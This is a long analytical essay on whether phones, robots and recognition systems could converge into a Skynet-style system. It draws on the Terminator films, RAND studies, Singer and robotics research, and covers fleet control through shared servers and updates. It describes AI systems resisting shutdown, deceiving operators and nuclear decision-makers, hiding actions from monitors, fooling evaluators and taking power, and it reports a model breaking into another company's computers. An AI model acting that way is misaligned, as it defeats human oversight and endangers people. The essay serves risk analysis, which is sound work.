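# Could phones, robots and recognition systems combine into a Skynet? The argument and the evidence

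## What a Skynet-style outcome is

Skynet is the fictional artificial intelligence that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, a series that began with James Cameron's *The Terminator* in 1984. The name has since become shorthand for the fear that phones, robots and recognition systems such as face-scanning software are merging with increasingly general AI, and that the combination could escape human control and use physical force against people. Sceptics reply that the merging is slow, and that people keep the power to forbid an action or shut the system down. Settling that dispute requires a definition of what would count as a Skynet, and the films are the obvious place to look for one.

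### The story in the films

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) tells the story most fully. A company, Cyberdyne Systems, builds Skynet as a defence network for the American military, and the government gives it control of strategic defence, with no human decisions involved. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns very fast, and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its alarmed operators try to switch it off, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States. Three billion people die, a figure WTOP repeated in a July 2026 article on the films. Machines then hunt the survivors until a human resistance defeats Skynet in 2029. *Terminator 3* (2003) makes Skynet harder to stop by having it spread over the internet like a virus and run on thousands of servers, with no central computer for the heroes to blow up as they had planned.

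The fifth film, *Terminator Genisys* (2015), comes closest to the argument about phones. In the film's 2017, Cyberdyne is about to launch Genisys, an operating system for phones, tablets and other devices that is really Skynet under a new name. Film Comment's *Deep Focus* calls it an app and blames humanity's downfall in the film on customers who want all their gadgets on one cloud. h2g2's *Terminator Genisys*, a plot summary, adds that Genisys also links to the American military. Most of the danger comes from that link, because the phones give Genisys reach but the armed forces have the weapons. The heroes wreck Cyberdyne's complex before the launch, so the film never shows what the phones would have done.

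### Four conditions

People use the word "Skynet" loosely. According to WTOP, "Skynet Day" is now a nickname for 22 July 2026, because an OpenAI model broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The same article quotes a Reddit user who likened Lavender to Skynet. Lavender is Israeli military software that ranks people for intelligence officers by how likely they are to be militants. The two cases differ greatly from each other, and even more from Judgment Day in the Terminator films.

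A stricter meaning is more useful. In a Skynet-style outcome, a machine system acts against the people responsible for it and uses physical force on a large scale, and those people cannot stop it. This definition has four conditions, each less simple than it looks.

A Skynet-style outcome requires one system, or a group that acts together. Ten thousand robots count as one system if they run copies of the same model and follow the same plan, but not if they break down in the same month for unrelated reasons. The system doesn't need a central computer. In *Terminator 3*, Skynet is software spread across many computers.

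The system has to act against the people responsible for it, meaning its developers, its owners and whoever commands it. This means pursuing something they do not want and continuing when they object. A machine that does terrible things on orders does not meet this condition.

The system has to use physical force on a large scale. Force includes both harming people's bodies and destroying what keeps them alive. There is no exact threshold for a large scale, but a sensible minimum is the scale of a battle rather than an accident. Force that the system provokes from others must also count. Otherwise Skynet itself would only partly meet this condition, because the missiles that hit the United States on Judgment Day are Russian.

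A Skynet-style outcome also requires that the people responsible for the system, with whatever help they can get, cannot stop it before it has done harm on that scale. A switch that works within minutes would prevent such an outcome. The outcome still counts as Skynet-style if people defeat the system later, as the resistance does in the films after three decades of war.

This list leaves out time travel, which matters only to the plots. It also leaves out humanoid bodies because Skynet doesn't depend on them. It does most of its killing with missiles, and in *Terminator Salvation* (2009) its forces include aircraft, tanks and swimming machines.

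A Skynet-style outcome does not require a conscious machine, although many people treat consciousness as central. For *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, Stone (2025) asked several experts about it. The linguist Emily Bender told her that there is no "I" inside today's chatbots and that users imagine a mind. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in machines and humans, thinks it impossible to know whether machines will ever be self-aware, since nobody understands how self-awareness arises in people. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, holds that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being self-aware. All three can be right. If a system launches missiles against its operators' wishes, the missiles land whether or not the system experiences anything. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more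 than a hundred experts, likewise defines deception and similar capabilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

A Skynet-style outcome does not require hatred either. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told Stone that he finds the whole scenario implausible. He thinks people who expect AI to turn on humanity are projecting onto it the values of startup founders, who want growth at any cost. That would be a strong objection if the outcome required a machine with a founder's ambition, but it requires only a system whose goal differs from its operators' and which treats their interference as an obstacle. Whether real systems behave that way is a question for experiments. Mitchell raised the possibility that models which behave badly in tests are acting out the rogue-AI stories in their training data. This would not change the definition, and Mitchell herself asked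 what difference it makes to the people on the receiving end.

### The machinery, in plain terms

The films are vague about what Skynet runs on. Discussion of the real thing relies on half a dozen terms.

A *foundation model* is a large neural network that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to many jobs. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. When the network gets a training example wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, which is why these models are flexible and why they surprise their makers. Language models are the best-known kind. The same language model can draft a complaint to a landlord, translate a menu and repair a spreadsheet formula.

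A chatbot asked about a leaking tap gives advice and then waits for the next message. An *AI agent* is a model with tools and a goal, and it takes many steps on its own. Given the same problem, it might search for plumbers, write to three of them, compare the replies and put an appointment in the calendar.

A *recognition system* identifies faces, voices, objects or patterns of behaviour in data from sensors or communications. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face contains one, and so does a doorbell camera that can tell a visitor from a cat. As Bengio and colleagues explain, the first layers of an image network may pick out edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The system produces a label or a match, which a person or another system then has to act on.

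A single network can now both interpret what a robot's cameras see and control its movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a survey, defines a *vision-language-action model* as a system that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and directly generates the commands that move the robot. The definition excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. If a robot with such a model is told to put the cup in the sink, one network has to find the cup, interpret the instruction and move the arm. More traditional designs split this work between separate modules for perception, planning and control. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing vision-language-action models, classes them as foundation models and describes how they combine the images, the instruction and sensor data on the robot's own position into one shared representation. Some recent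 models then refine the proposed movement over several passes.

*General AI* is a system that can do most kinds of mental work a person can, including work its makers never had in mind. It differs from "general-purpose AI", which Bengio and colleagues use for any system that handles a variety of tasks, including today's chatbots. They reserve "artificial general intelligence" for AI that matches or exceeds human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Bengio doubts there will be a clear day when AI reaches that level because, as he told Stone, machine abilities grow so unevenly. The definition of general AI covers only mental work, so a system could qualify by doing such work and still be unable to pick up a cup.

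The last term, *misalignment*, is a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It can arise when training rewards the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was right, without making the answers any better. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the training signal is correct. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which looked the same during training as learning to collect the coin.

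### Loss of control

Researchers and governments usually write about *loss of control* and rarely mention Skynet. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control being extremely costly or impossible. Their definition has unusually broad backing, since more than thirty countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on their work.

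A Skynet-style outcome would require three things. The AI system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as hiding its behaviour from monitors or carrying out long plans. It must have a propensity to use them that way, whether through misalignment or because somebody told it to. And people must deploy it where it has, or can get, the opportunity to do harm. On deployment, Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can use to affect the world, and what it has permission to do. Skynet is an extreme case in all three respects, because the American government connects it to the nuclear arsenal and lets it fire.

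Loss of control is mostly a broader idea than a Skynet-style outcome, because it does not require physical force and includes cases where someone deliberately sets a system loose. It is narrower in one respect, because it concerns general-purpose AI, while a specialised military computer could in principle meet all four conditions of a Skynet-style outcome. Bengio and colleagues report deep disagreement about how likely loss of control is. Some experts consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never be capable of it or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

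### Near misses and hard cases

Several bad outcomes resemble Skynet without being one. Leaving them out is no verdict on how bad they are, or how likely.

The simplest case is a single robot that malfunctions. A factory arm that hits a worker uses force nobody wanted, but the harm is limited and a colleague can press the emergency stop. A government that sends armed robots against its own citizens or a neighbouring country is far more serious, and its victims may be unable to stop it. But the robots are doing what the people in charge want. The danger comes from the government, so making the robots more obedient would not help the victims.

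An accidental war between automated systems comes closer to a Skynet-style outcome. Suppose two countries each let software answer attacks, one side's radar mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, and the two systems exchange strikes faster than any general can follow. The systems would be using large-scale force without a human decision, and there may be no time to stop them. Yet each would be following its owner's rules, and they would be fighting each other rather than carrying out a common plan, so the failure would lie in the arrangement between the countries.

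A gradual handover of decisions to AI involves no battle. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that their own control wears away, without any system having to defy anyone. Human extinction means that no one survives, whatever the cause. A Skynet-style outcome could kill a hundred thousand people and leave billions alive, while an engineered pandemic could cause extinction without any machine revolting. Bengio's example, in Stone, is a terrorist who uses an AI tool trained in virology.

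Three harder cases test the definition. In the first, a criminal hacks a large fleet of delivery robots and drives them into crowds. This is mass murder with a stolen weapon rather than a Skynet-style outcome, because the robots do exactly what the criminal wants. It can appear to meet every condition because the robots act against their owners on a large scale and the owners are helpless. The case would qualify if the hacker were instead an AI agent that nobody had told to attack anything, because the agent would be acting against its own operators and using the fleet as its weapon.

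A single drone that picks the wrong target is too small a case, but the harm would be large if a faulty update made thousands of drones do so while their radio links were down and nobody could call them back. Whether this is a Skynet-style outcome depends on why the drones fire. If they would stop killing the wrong people once they recognized targets perfectly, they had the right goal and were misreading the scene, so the outcome doesn't qualify. It does qualify if the killing would continue even with perfect recognition, because then the goal itself is wrong. The agent in the coin game had this second kind of fault, since it would have walked past the coin however well it could see.

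The last case is an AI that takes power through money and persuasion alone. It makes a fortune by trading, buys companies and wins over officials, until its developers can no longer get anyone to switch it off. This is a full loss of control, and many people would fear it more than robots, but it is not a Skynet-style outcome because nobody has used force. It would become one if the AI paid militias to fight, because their violence would count as part of the AI's campaign, just as Russia's missiles count as part of Skynet's war.

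## The argument from convergence and its six premises

The idea that phones, robots and recognition systems could combine into something like Skynet developed piecemeal over about twenty-five years, often through the work of people worried about other things. *Convergence* means the merging of separate technologies, and it comes in three degrees. Devices can share parts, as when a phone and a drone contain the same kind of camera. They can share a model, so that copies of one trained network run in all of them. Or they can share command, so that many devices take their instructions or updates from one source. A Skynet built out of everyday devices needs shared command, which the early statements of the argument barely mention.

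### How the argument took shape

In an influential early warning published in *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us*, Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. Barker, in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, highlights Joy's claim that these technologies could cause "whole new classes of accidents and abuses" and put them within wide reach. Dixon (2000) soon linked the essay to films, covering it in *Manifest Technology* in October 2000 under a headline about whether the future would be *Star Trek* or *Terminator*. However, Joy's three technologies include robots but not phones or recognition systems.

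The general AI part of the argument has a different origin. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that no physical law stops people from arranging matter so that it computes better than a brain. A machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, an idea they credited to Irving Good in 1965. They imagined it outsmarting financial markets, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that nobody understands. They argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can. Wei reposted the passage under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*, making a connection to Skynet that the four scientists had not. The passage doesn't mention robots, and the machine it describes gets its power from its intelligence, so the scientists'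 argument doesn't depend on phones and vacuum cleaners running the same software.

In *Autonomous killing machines won’t look like the Terminator*, the statistician Jeff Leek (2015) argued that an autonomous weapon would probably be a drone and would need only three abilities: flying by itself, choosing whom to target, and finding and attacking those people. He was responding to press coverage that used pictures of the Terminator to illustrate a recent appeal by prominent scientists and businesspeople for governments not to build such weapons. Autopilots could already fly a drone, and surveillance programmes already collected the data for choosing targets, though Leek expected many mistakes because genuine targets are so rare. To find people, a drone could photograph faces and match them using neural networks that had become small enough to run on a phone. Leek thought someone could combine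 the three abilities immediately.

Leek feared that the drone would work badly, and he asked readers to consider how well Facebook, Amazon and Google guess what they might like. His scenario doesn't require general AI or a machine that rebels.

Dmitry Grishin, an investor who co-founded the Russian internet company Mail.Ru, described convergence most directly, and he was optimistic about it. In 2017 he compared a future "universal" robot with the smartphone. According to Business Insider's *A robot that will replace your smartphone is already in the works*, he reasoned that the phone's technologies developed separately and companies merged them once all were mature. He expected speech recognition, computer vision and mechanical engineering to merge in the same way into something like C-3PO, the talkative droid in *Star Wars*. The phone's technologies took more than a century to come together.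 Photographic cameras went on sale in 1839, the first radio transmitter dates from 1887, and the iPhone arrived in 2007. Grishin did not say how far along the robot was.

His comparison supports the idea that robots will become more capable by incorporating mature parts. It gives much less support to the idea that they will act together. Combining a camera, a radio and a screen in each smartphone does not put a billion smartphones under central control.

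In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on national security, made that further step explicit. They treat robots, driverless cars and drones as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be general AI, and warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI-enabled power. They reason that many robots may share a vulnerability, so an attacker who finds it could give orders to all of them, and general AI would let each machine carry out its orders intelligently. They acknowledge that experts disagree about when general AI will arrive, and that robot models still have many practical problems. They also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

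By September 2026, newspapers were reporting a version of the argument that went well beyond robots. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz describe the worry that companies will give AI systems more autonomy and connect them to power grids, stock markets and military weapons. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told them that such dangers are very far away and that he worries far more about an escaped virus.

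### The six premises

That same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety, admitted that he found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI ends humanity. Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) sets his remark beside that of Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on extreme risks and thinks the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water". A vague scenario is hard to believe and just as hard to refute. Broken into steps, the argument from convergence has six premises:

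1. The devices come under one system.
2. The system is competent in the physical world.
3. The system acts against its operators.
4. It commands enough force, whether people gave it that force or it took it.
5. People cannot stop it in time.
6. It can last without people, or it can make people serve it.

Critics who make the common objection that integration is slow are disputing the premises that the devices will come under one system and that this system will be competent. People who trust human oversight deny that humans will give a system dangerous force, or that they will be unable to stop it if it misuses that force. The argument needs all six premises, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them.

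### Removing one premise at a time

A scenario in Vermeer and colleagues' paper shows what each premise contributes. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Driverless cars block the highways so that emergency services can't get through, and driverless locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack disrupts a third of America's container shipping capacity. Suppose an AI agent is responsible for the attack, though nobody told it to attack anything.

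The agent would do less damage if the machines did not all come under one system. It might take over one company's delivery vans, but the cars, drones and locomotives would run other software and take updates from other firms. Some tanks would burn, but the roads would stay open and the fire engines would arrive. Michael Dyer, a computer scientist, gave Live Science's *Science Fiction or Fact* a scenario that also depends on whether the machines share a system. People try to cut the electricity to a robot factory that is ignoring commands, but robots run the power station and refuse. People then try to stop the supply trucks, but the drivers are robots too. If the power station ran on unrelated software, the factory would lose power. To keep command divided, Vermeer and colleagues suggest letting robots accept updates only while they are parked and wired to an authorised charging station.

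If the system had command of the machines but no competence, the vans would stall at the first closed gate and the robots would drop what they were carrying. Thousands of clumsy machines could still hurt people, but they could not carry out a plan that has to change when a road is blocked.

If the system is not acting against its operators, the same fires are an act of war or sabotage, planned by a foreign government and carried out by machines that obeyed it. Vermeer and colleagues mainly have this kind of case in mind. They sort the threats by who is behind them, from lone criminals through organised groups to hostile states, and include a misaligned AI as an additional possibility in their worst cases. Their paper therefore supports the claim that many machines could come under one hostile command well, but it gives little reason to expect the hostility to come from the AI itself.

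Without enough force, the system might control every phone and robot vacuum cleaner in California and still be able to do little more than spy and lie. Vermeer and colleagues observe that a hacked Roomba can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. Force can also come from sources other than weapons. Large drones can do damage by crashing into a crowd, and in a separate RAND scenario an AI controls water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. People can also hand force over, as the American government does in the films when it gives Skynet the missiles. Shlomo Zilberstein, another computer scientist, told Live Science that it was already possible to build such a system, but he thought no nuclear power would do so because nobody would risk a bug.

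If people can stop the system in time, the plot fails. For example, a dispatcher could notice vans heading for the port from all over the city and send a command that makes them pull over. The time available depends on the weapon, since a van takes an hour to cross Los Angeles, while a missile can reach another continent in about 30 minutes.

The premise that the system could last without people is the least straightforward, because a short attack may not depend on it. An attack on a port could be over in a morning, and a system that started a nuclear war would need to last only until the missiles had launched. Either could meet the definition of a Skynet-style outcome even if the system then shut down for lack of electricity. The premise matters for a longer war, because machines that hunt survivors for three decades need fuel, spare parts and new machines. If nobody supplies these, willingly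 or under threat, the war ends when the stocks run out.

The other premise with limited reach is the one about bringing devices under one system, which matters only for the route through everyday machines. Skynet in *Terminator 2* doesn't need anyone's phone because it has the arsenal, and a government that automated its missiles could also skip that route.

### Singer's conditions

P. W. Singer, a defence analyst then at the Brookings Institution, drew up a list of his own while promoting *Wired for War* (2009), his book on military robots. The American forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 had only a handful of unmanned aircraft and no unmanned ground vehicles; six years later the military had more than 7,000 drones and 12,000 ground robots. Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, set four conditions for a Skynet-like takeover:

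- The machines have a survival instinct or a will to power.
- They are more intelligent than people and have no empathy or ethics.
- They can fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help.
- People have no useful fail-safes or other means of controlling the machines' decisions.

Singer thought the world of 2009 was nowhere near this. Armies buy robots to be destroyed in place of soldiers, so giving the robots a survival instinct would defeat the purpose. The Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, could fly 3,000 miles and stay in the air for 24 hours without a pilot, but people still had to refuel it.

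In an interview for Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won’t Ever Happen*, he replaced the premise of superior intelligence with one about surprise. He expected very intelligent machines to follow slightly less intelligent ones, and somebody to push back at each stage, but he conceded that progress might eventually become too fast for people to see. He also pointed out that an army does not want a robot with an off switch on its back that an enemy can reach.

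Singer's list doesn't include bringing separate devices under one system or acquiring force. Both omissions make sense because he was writing about military robots, which already have a commander and are sometimes armed. His first condition is stricter than necessary, since a goal that conflicts with the operators' goals would be enough.

Singer gave the standard reply to his own list, that a superintelligent machine would find a way around each barrier, as Skynet does when it tricks and blackmails people into helping it. He concluded that *The Matrix* is a better guide than *The Terminator*, because people already depend on technology that few of them understand. He asked why machines would bother to plot a takeover when people can't do anything important without them. His concern is closer to a gradual loss of control than to a war.

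### The RAND extinction study

Michael Vermeer, the lead author of RAND's robot paper, had earlier worked with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon on *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. Their hypothesis, as Vermeer describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and set aside whether any AI would try.

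Of the cases the team studied, the nuclear one posed the least threat to human survival. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the three routes to nuclear use that the team considered. A government might put AI into the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. An AI might deceive the people in that chain, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical signals. Or it might break into the systems, most likely through computer networks. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by any of these routes. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, there would be less ash than from the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, so some people would survive.

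This conclusion combines two findings. One is that an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The other, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, is that strict safeguards "at present" keep AI from causing a nuclear launch. The team expected this could change if AI entered the decision chain or got into the systems without authorisation. Only the safeguards matter for a Skynet-style outcome, and governments can weaken them.

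The claim about survivors is also open to dispute. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that a commission of the medal journal *The Lancet* says both nuclear war and the misuse of AI have "extinction potential" this century. The commission stresses that famine after a nuclear war would reach every region of the world. But such a famine would not necessarily kill everyone, and the journal's editors consider both dangers unlikely, so the disagreement with RAND may be smaller than it looks.

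The team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. Communities that had isolated themselves would be the hardest to reach. An AI would need human helpers or generally capable robots to make and release the pathogens, and it would have to keep hunting survivors after the people who maintained its power supply were dead. In the report, as quoted by The Sociable, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. Vermeer's article makes the slightly stronger claim that pandemics are a plausible extinction threat.

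The third case was malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to do harm. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere for humans to live. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of its hypothesis. It was unsure what AI would contribute, since the gases would be just as dangerous whoever made them. Any culprit would have to produce them on a huge scale and hide this from international monitoring.

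An attacker could also combine methods, for instance by using nuclear weapons on the places that a pandemic had spared. The team thought that none of the three cases could lead to extinction by accident, and that each would be immensely difficult to carry out. That difficulty is reassuring, but the hypothesis is less so, because the word "conclusively" means that a merely plausible scenario would not refute it.

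The team used the three cases to derive four things an AI would need, and concluded that the AI's project would fail if any of them were missing. The table matches these four needs and Singer's conditions to the six premises.

| Premise | Singer, 2009 | RAND extinction study, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices come under one system | Not listed | Control of key physical systems, in part |
| Competent in the physical world | Superior intelligence, in part | Not listed separately |
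| Acts against its operators | Survival instinct or will to power, with no empathy or ethics | An objective of causing extinction |
| Commands enough force | Not listed | Control of key physical systems |
| People cannot stop it in time | No useful fail-safes; surprise, in the interview | Ability to hide its actions |
| Lasts without people, or makes them serve it | Robots that fuel, repair and reproduce themselves | Ability to operate without human support; ability to persuade people |

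Both lists include machines that can manage without people, but the six premises also allow for people keeping the system going because it has persuaded, paid or threatened them. RAND treats persuasion as something an AI needs in addition to self-sufficiency, because nobody would be left to persuade by the end of an extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could order some people to kill the rest.

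RAND's requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective is also far more demanding than a Skynet-style outcome needs. An AI agent could burn the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach to stop its operators from reaching it, without wanting to harm anyone in Peru. Vermeer says his team counted only the death of every human being, not global catastrophe or the collapse of society. Even Judgment Day would not meet that standard, because enough people survive to win the war. Loss of control requires even less than a Skynet-style outcome, because it need not involve any force.

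## Whether phones, robots and recognition systems are becoming one system

The Romo is a robot vacuum cleaner that the Chinese drone maker DJI released in 2025. It navigates around furniture using technology from DJI's drones, including their obstacle-detection imaging and a fisheye vision sensor, according to PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026). The vacuum and the drones share parts, but a drone crash doesn't affect the vacuum. Romos are linked to each other through DJI's servers, which can send commands to all of them. In early 2026 a hobbyist discovered that the servers also accepted commands from him.

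People call both of these things convergence, but only the servers let anyone control many machines at once. Whether devices are coming under one system depends on how far their parts, models and command have each merged, and these have merged at very different speeds.

### Phone parts in other machines

The best example of an aircraft built with phone parts is NASA's Ingenuity, a small helicopter that first flew on Mars in April 2021. Its main processor was a Snapdragon 801, which Qualcomm designed for phones and Samsung used in the Galaxy S5. Its colour camera had a Sony image sensor of a type used in phones, and a Bosch chip made for phones and wearables measured its motion. It ran on commercial lithium-ion cells, and an off-the-shelf radio linked it to the rover that had carried it to Mars.

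Drones and robots on Earth have also benefited from the phone industry. A phone senses which way up it is so it can rotate the picture on its screen, and a drone needs the same measurement to stay level. Phone makers buy these sensors in enormous numbers, which has made them small and cheap for other buyers too.

But a robot also needs actuators, the motors and gears that move its joints. Phones don't have these, and no phone maker had any reason to develop them. The American government worries about the supply of actuators, grippers, batteries and sensors because a handful of countries increasingly dominate their manufacture, as The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* explains.

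Shared parts make robots cheaper and so more numerous, but they don't make the robots act together.

### One model in many bodies

Robot developers used to train a separate control program for each robot, task and setting. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works on models that connect seeing, language and movement. One early system, RT-1, learned from about 130,000 recorded attempts by 13 robots of a single type. Open X-Embodiment, a later collection that many academic groups train on, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions.

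Developers build the newer systems by taking a model that has already learned about images and language from the internet and training it to produce movements. Someone might, for example, tell a humanoid robot built this way to clear the table.

First, a language model that can also interpret images uses images of the table to break the job into steps, the first of which might be "pick up the blue cup". A system called Hi Robot works like this, and it accepts corrections during the task, so the owner can tell it to leave the plates.

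Next, a vision-language-action model turns that step into a chunk of movements for the next moment or so. It works in chunks because a large model may run only a few times a second, while a robot needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly.

Finally, a low-level controller turns the movements into motor forces and keeps the robot balanced. It doesn't need to recognise objects such as cups. It runs faster than the other two and makes constant small corrections. If a child bumps into the robot, the controller has to respond before the larger models have processed the next image.

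Kadam and Parsa write the division between the planner and the movement model as a product of two probabilities:

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_{0:t}) = \pi_{\text{high}}(z_t \mid I_{0:t}, \ell_t)\;\pi_{\text{low}}(A_t \mid I_t, q_t, z_t)$$

The left side is the probability that the robot makes the movements $A_t$, given everything it has observed up to time $t$. On the right, the planner uses the images so far, $I_{0:t}$, and the owner's instruction, $\ell_t$, to choose an intermediate step $z_t$. The movement model then chooses $A_t$ using that step, the current images $I_t$ and the joint positions $q_t$.

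Everything the planner contributes passes through $z_t$, which can be as simple as a sentence or a line drawn across an image. Different companies could therefore supply the planner and the movement model, and the same planner could direct very different machines.

Many robots don't divide the work this way. Some use a single network for both planning and movement. The larger part of Google's Gemini Robotics model runs in the cloud, and a smaller part on the robot produces the movements. Google hasn't described how it connects the two parts.

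Some models can already control several kinds of robot or vehicle. NavFoM can navigate for four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars. Gemini Robotics 1.5 transfers skills between two different pairs of robot arms and the humanoid Apollo. Alibaba's Qwen-VLA combines object handling with navigation, which researchers long treated as separate problems.

These models mostly handle recognition themselves, without a separate component, and the general model underneath can also describe the room or discuss it. Google's assistant on Android phones shares the Gemini name and uses models from the same family. A foundation model that sees, talks, plans and moves is therefore a real product line, although how well it moves is a separate question.

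None of this puts the robots under common control. Developers usually adjust a model to the particular robot, so copies of the same model come to differ. Most industrial models are trained mainly on their own company's data. Kadam and Parsa also found a growing group of models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A robot with such a model on board could keep working without an outside connection.

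Developers were also slow to pair the new models with hardware good enough to use them, according to *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025).

Devices that run the same model share its weaknesses. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn of a "monoculture", in which one or a few models become so dominant that a subtle flaw or harmful tendency turns up everywhere. They also expect a model's risks to change when it controls a robot, because its mistakes can then cause wrong movements as well as wrong sentences.

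Robots can share a flaw without sharing a plan. A harmful goal would be more serious, since every copy might have it from the start, but the copies would still need some way to coordinate.

### The phone as a key

A phone is a sensor that its owner buys, keeps charged and carries almost everywhere. Its location records and microphone can reveal more about the owner than a household robot could, and armed forces use phone data to find targets. The phone is also used to access the owner's money and prove their identity. Banks send login codes to it, and anyone who can use it to open the owner's email can usually reset the passwords to their other accounts.

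People increasingly use their phones to control other machines too. Romo owners use the DJI Home app. Unitree, a Chinese company that makes humanoid and four-legged robots, lets customers set up a new robot over Bluetooth, a short-range radio connection.

AI agents can now operate phones. The agent takes a screenshot, works out what is on it, and chooses where to tap or what to type. It repeats this with each new screen until it finishes the task or gets stuck. This works even with apps that weren't designed for agents, because the agent uses the same buttons as the owner.

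To do this, the agent needs permission to read the screen and to act on it. On Android, an ordinary app can get both through the accessibility service, which Google created for people who can't use a touchscreen in the usual way. The owner has to turn it on in the settings, which gives the app almost full control of the phone. Apple has long refused to give outside apps this kind of access to the iPhone. A manufacturer can give its built-in assistant broader permissions than any app from an app store.

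ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tried the built-in approach in December 2025 with a test version of its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone. Doubao could compare prices across several shopping apps and prepare an order, but the owner had to make the payment. Some owners soon had trouble logging in to WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and ByteDance disabled Doubao's control of the app. It then restricted Doubao's use in financial apps. Google began a more limited trial of its Gemini assistant in early 2026, starting with tasks such as ordering a taxi or a meal.

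An AI agent's ability to use a phone's apps matters more to the argument from convergence than the phone's camera does. A household might own a vacuum, a door lock and a car from three companies whose servers aren't connected, but control all three from apps on the same phone. An agent with permission to use that phone could operate all three devices without breaking into anything.

If one company ran such agents on a hundred million phones, it would have a way to work across different manufacturers' devices. The Doubao episode suggests that app makers will resist. The agents also hand control back to the user for payments, which is a real barrier. But both limits depend on commercial decisions that companies can reverse.

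### How one source reaches a whole fleet

A robot vacuum usually can't receive a command directly from the internet, because the home router blocks uninvited traffic. So the vacuum opens a connection to the manufacturer's server and keeps it open. When the owner presses "start" in the app, the app contacts the server, which checks that this person owns this vacuum and sends the command through the open connection.

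Updates can arrive the same way. The manufacturer releases new software, and each robot checks that it is genuine before installing it. One company can change how every robot in a fleet behaves in one night, without anyone visiting a house.

A stranger can give orders to other people's machines if the server stops checking ownership properly, and may be able to replace a robot's software if the robot stops checking updates properly.

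#### DJI's vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. With help from an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and wrote his own app. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, in *Fortune*).

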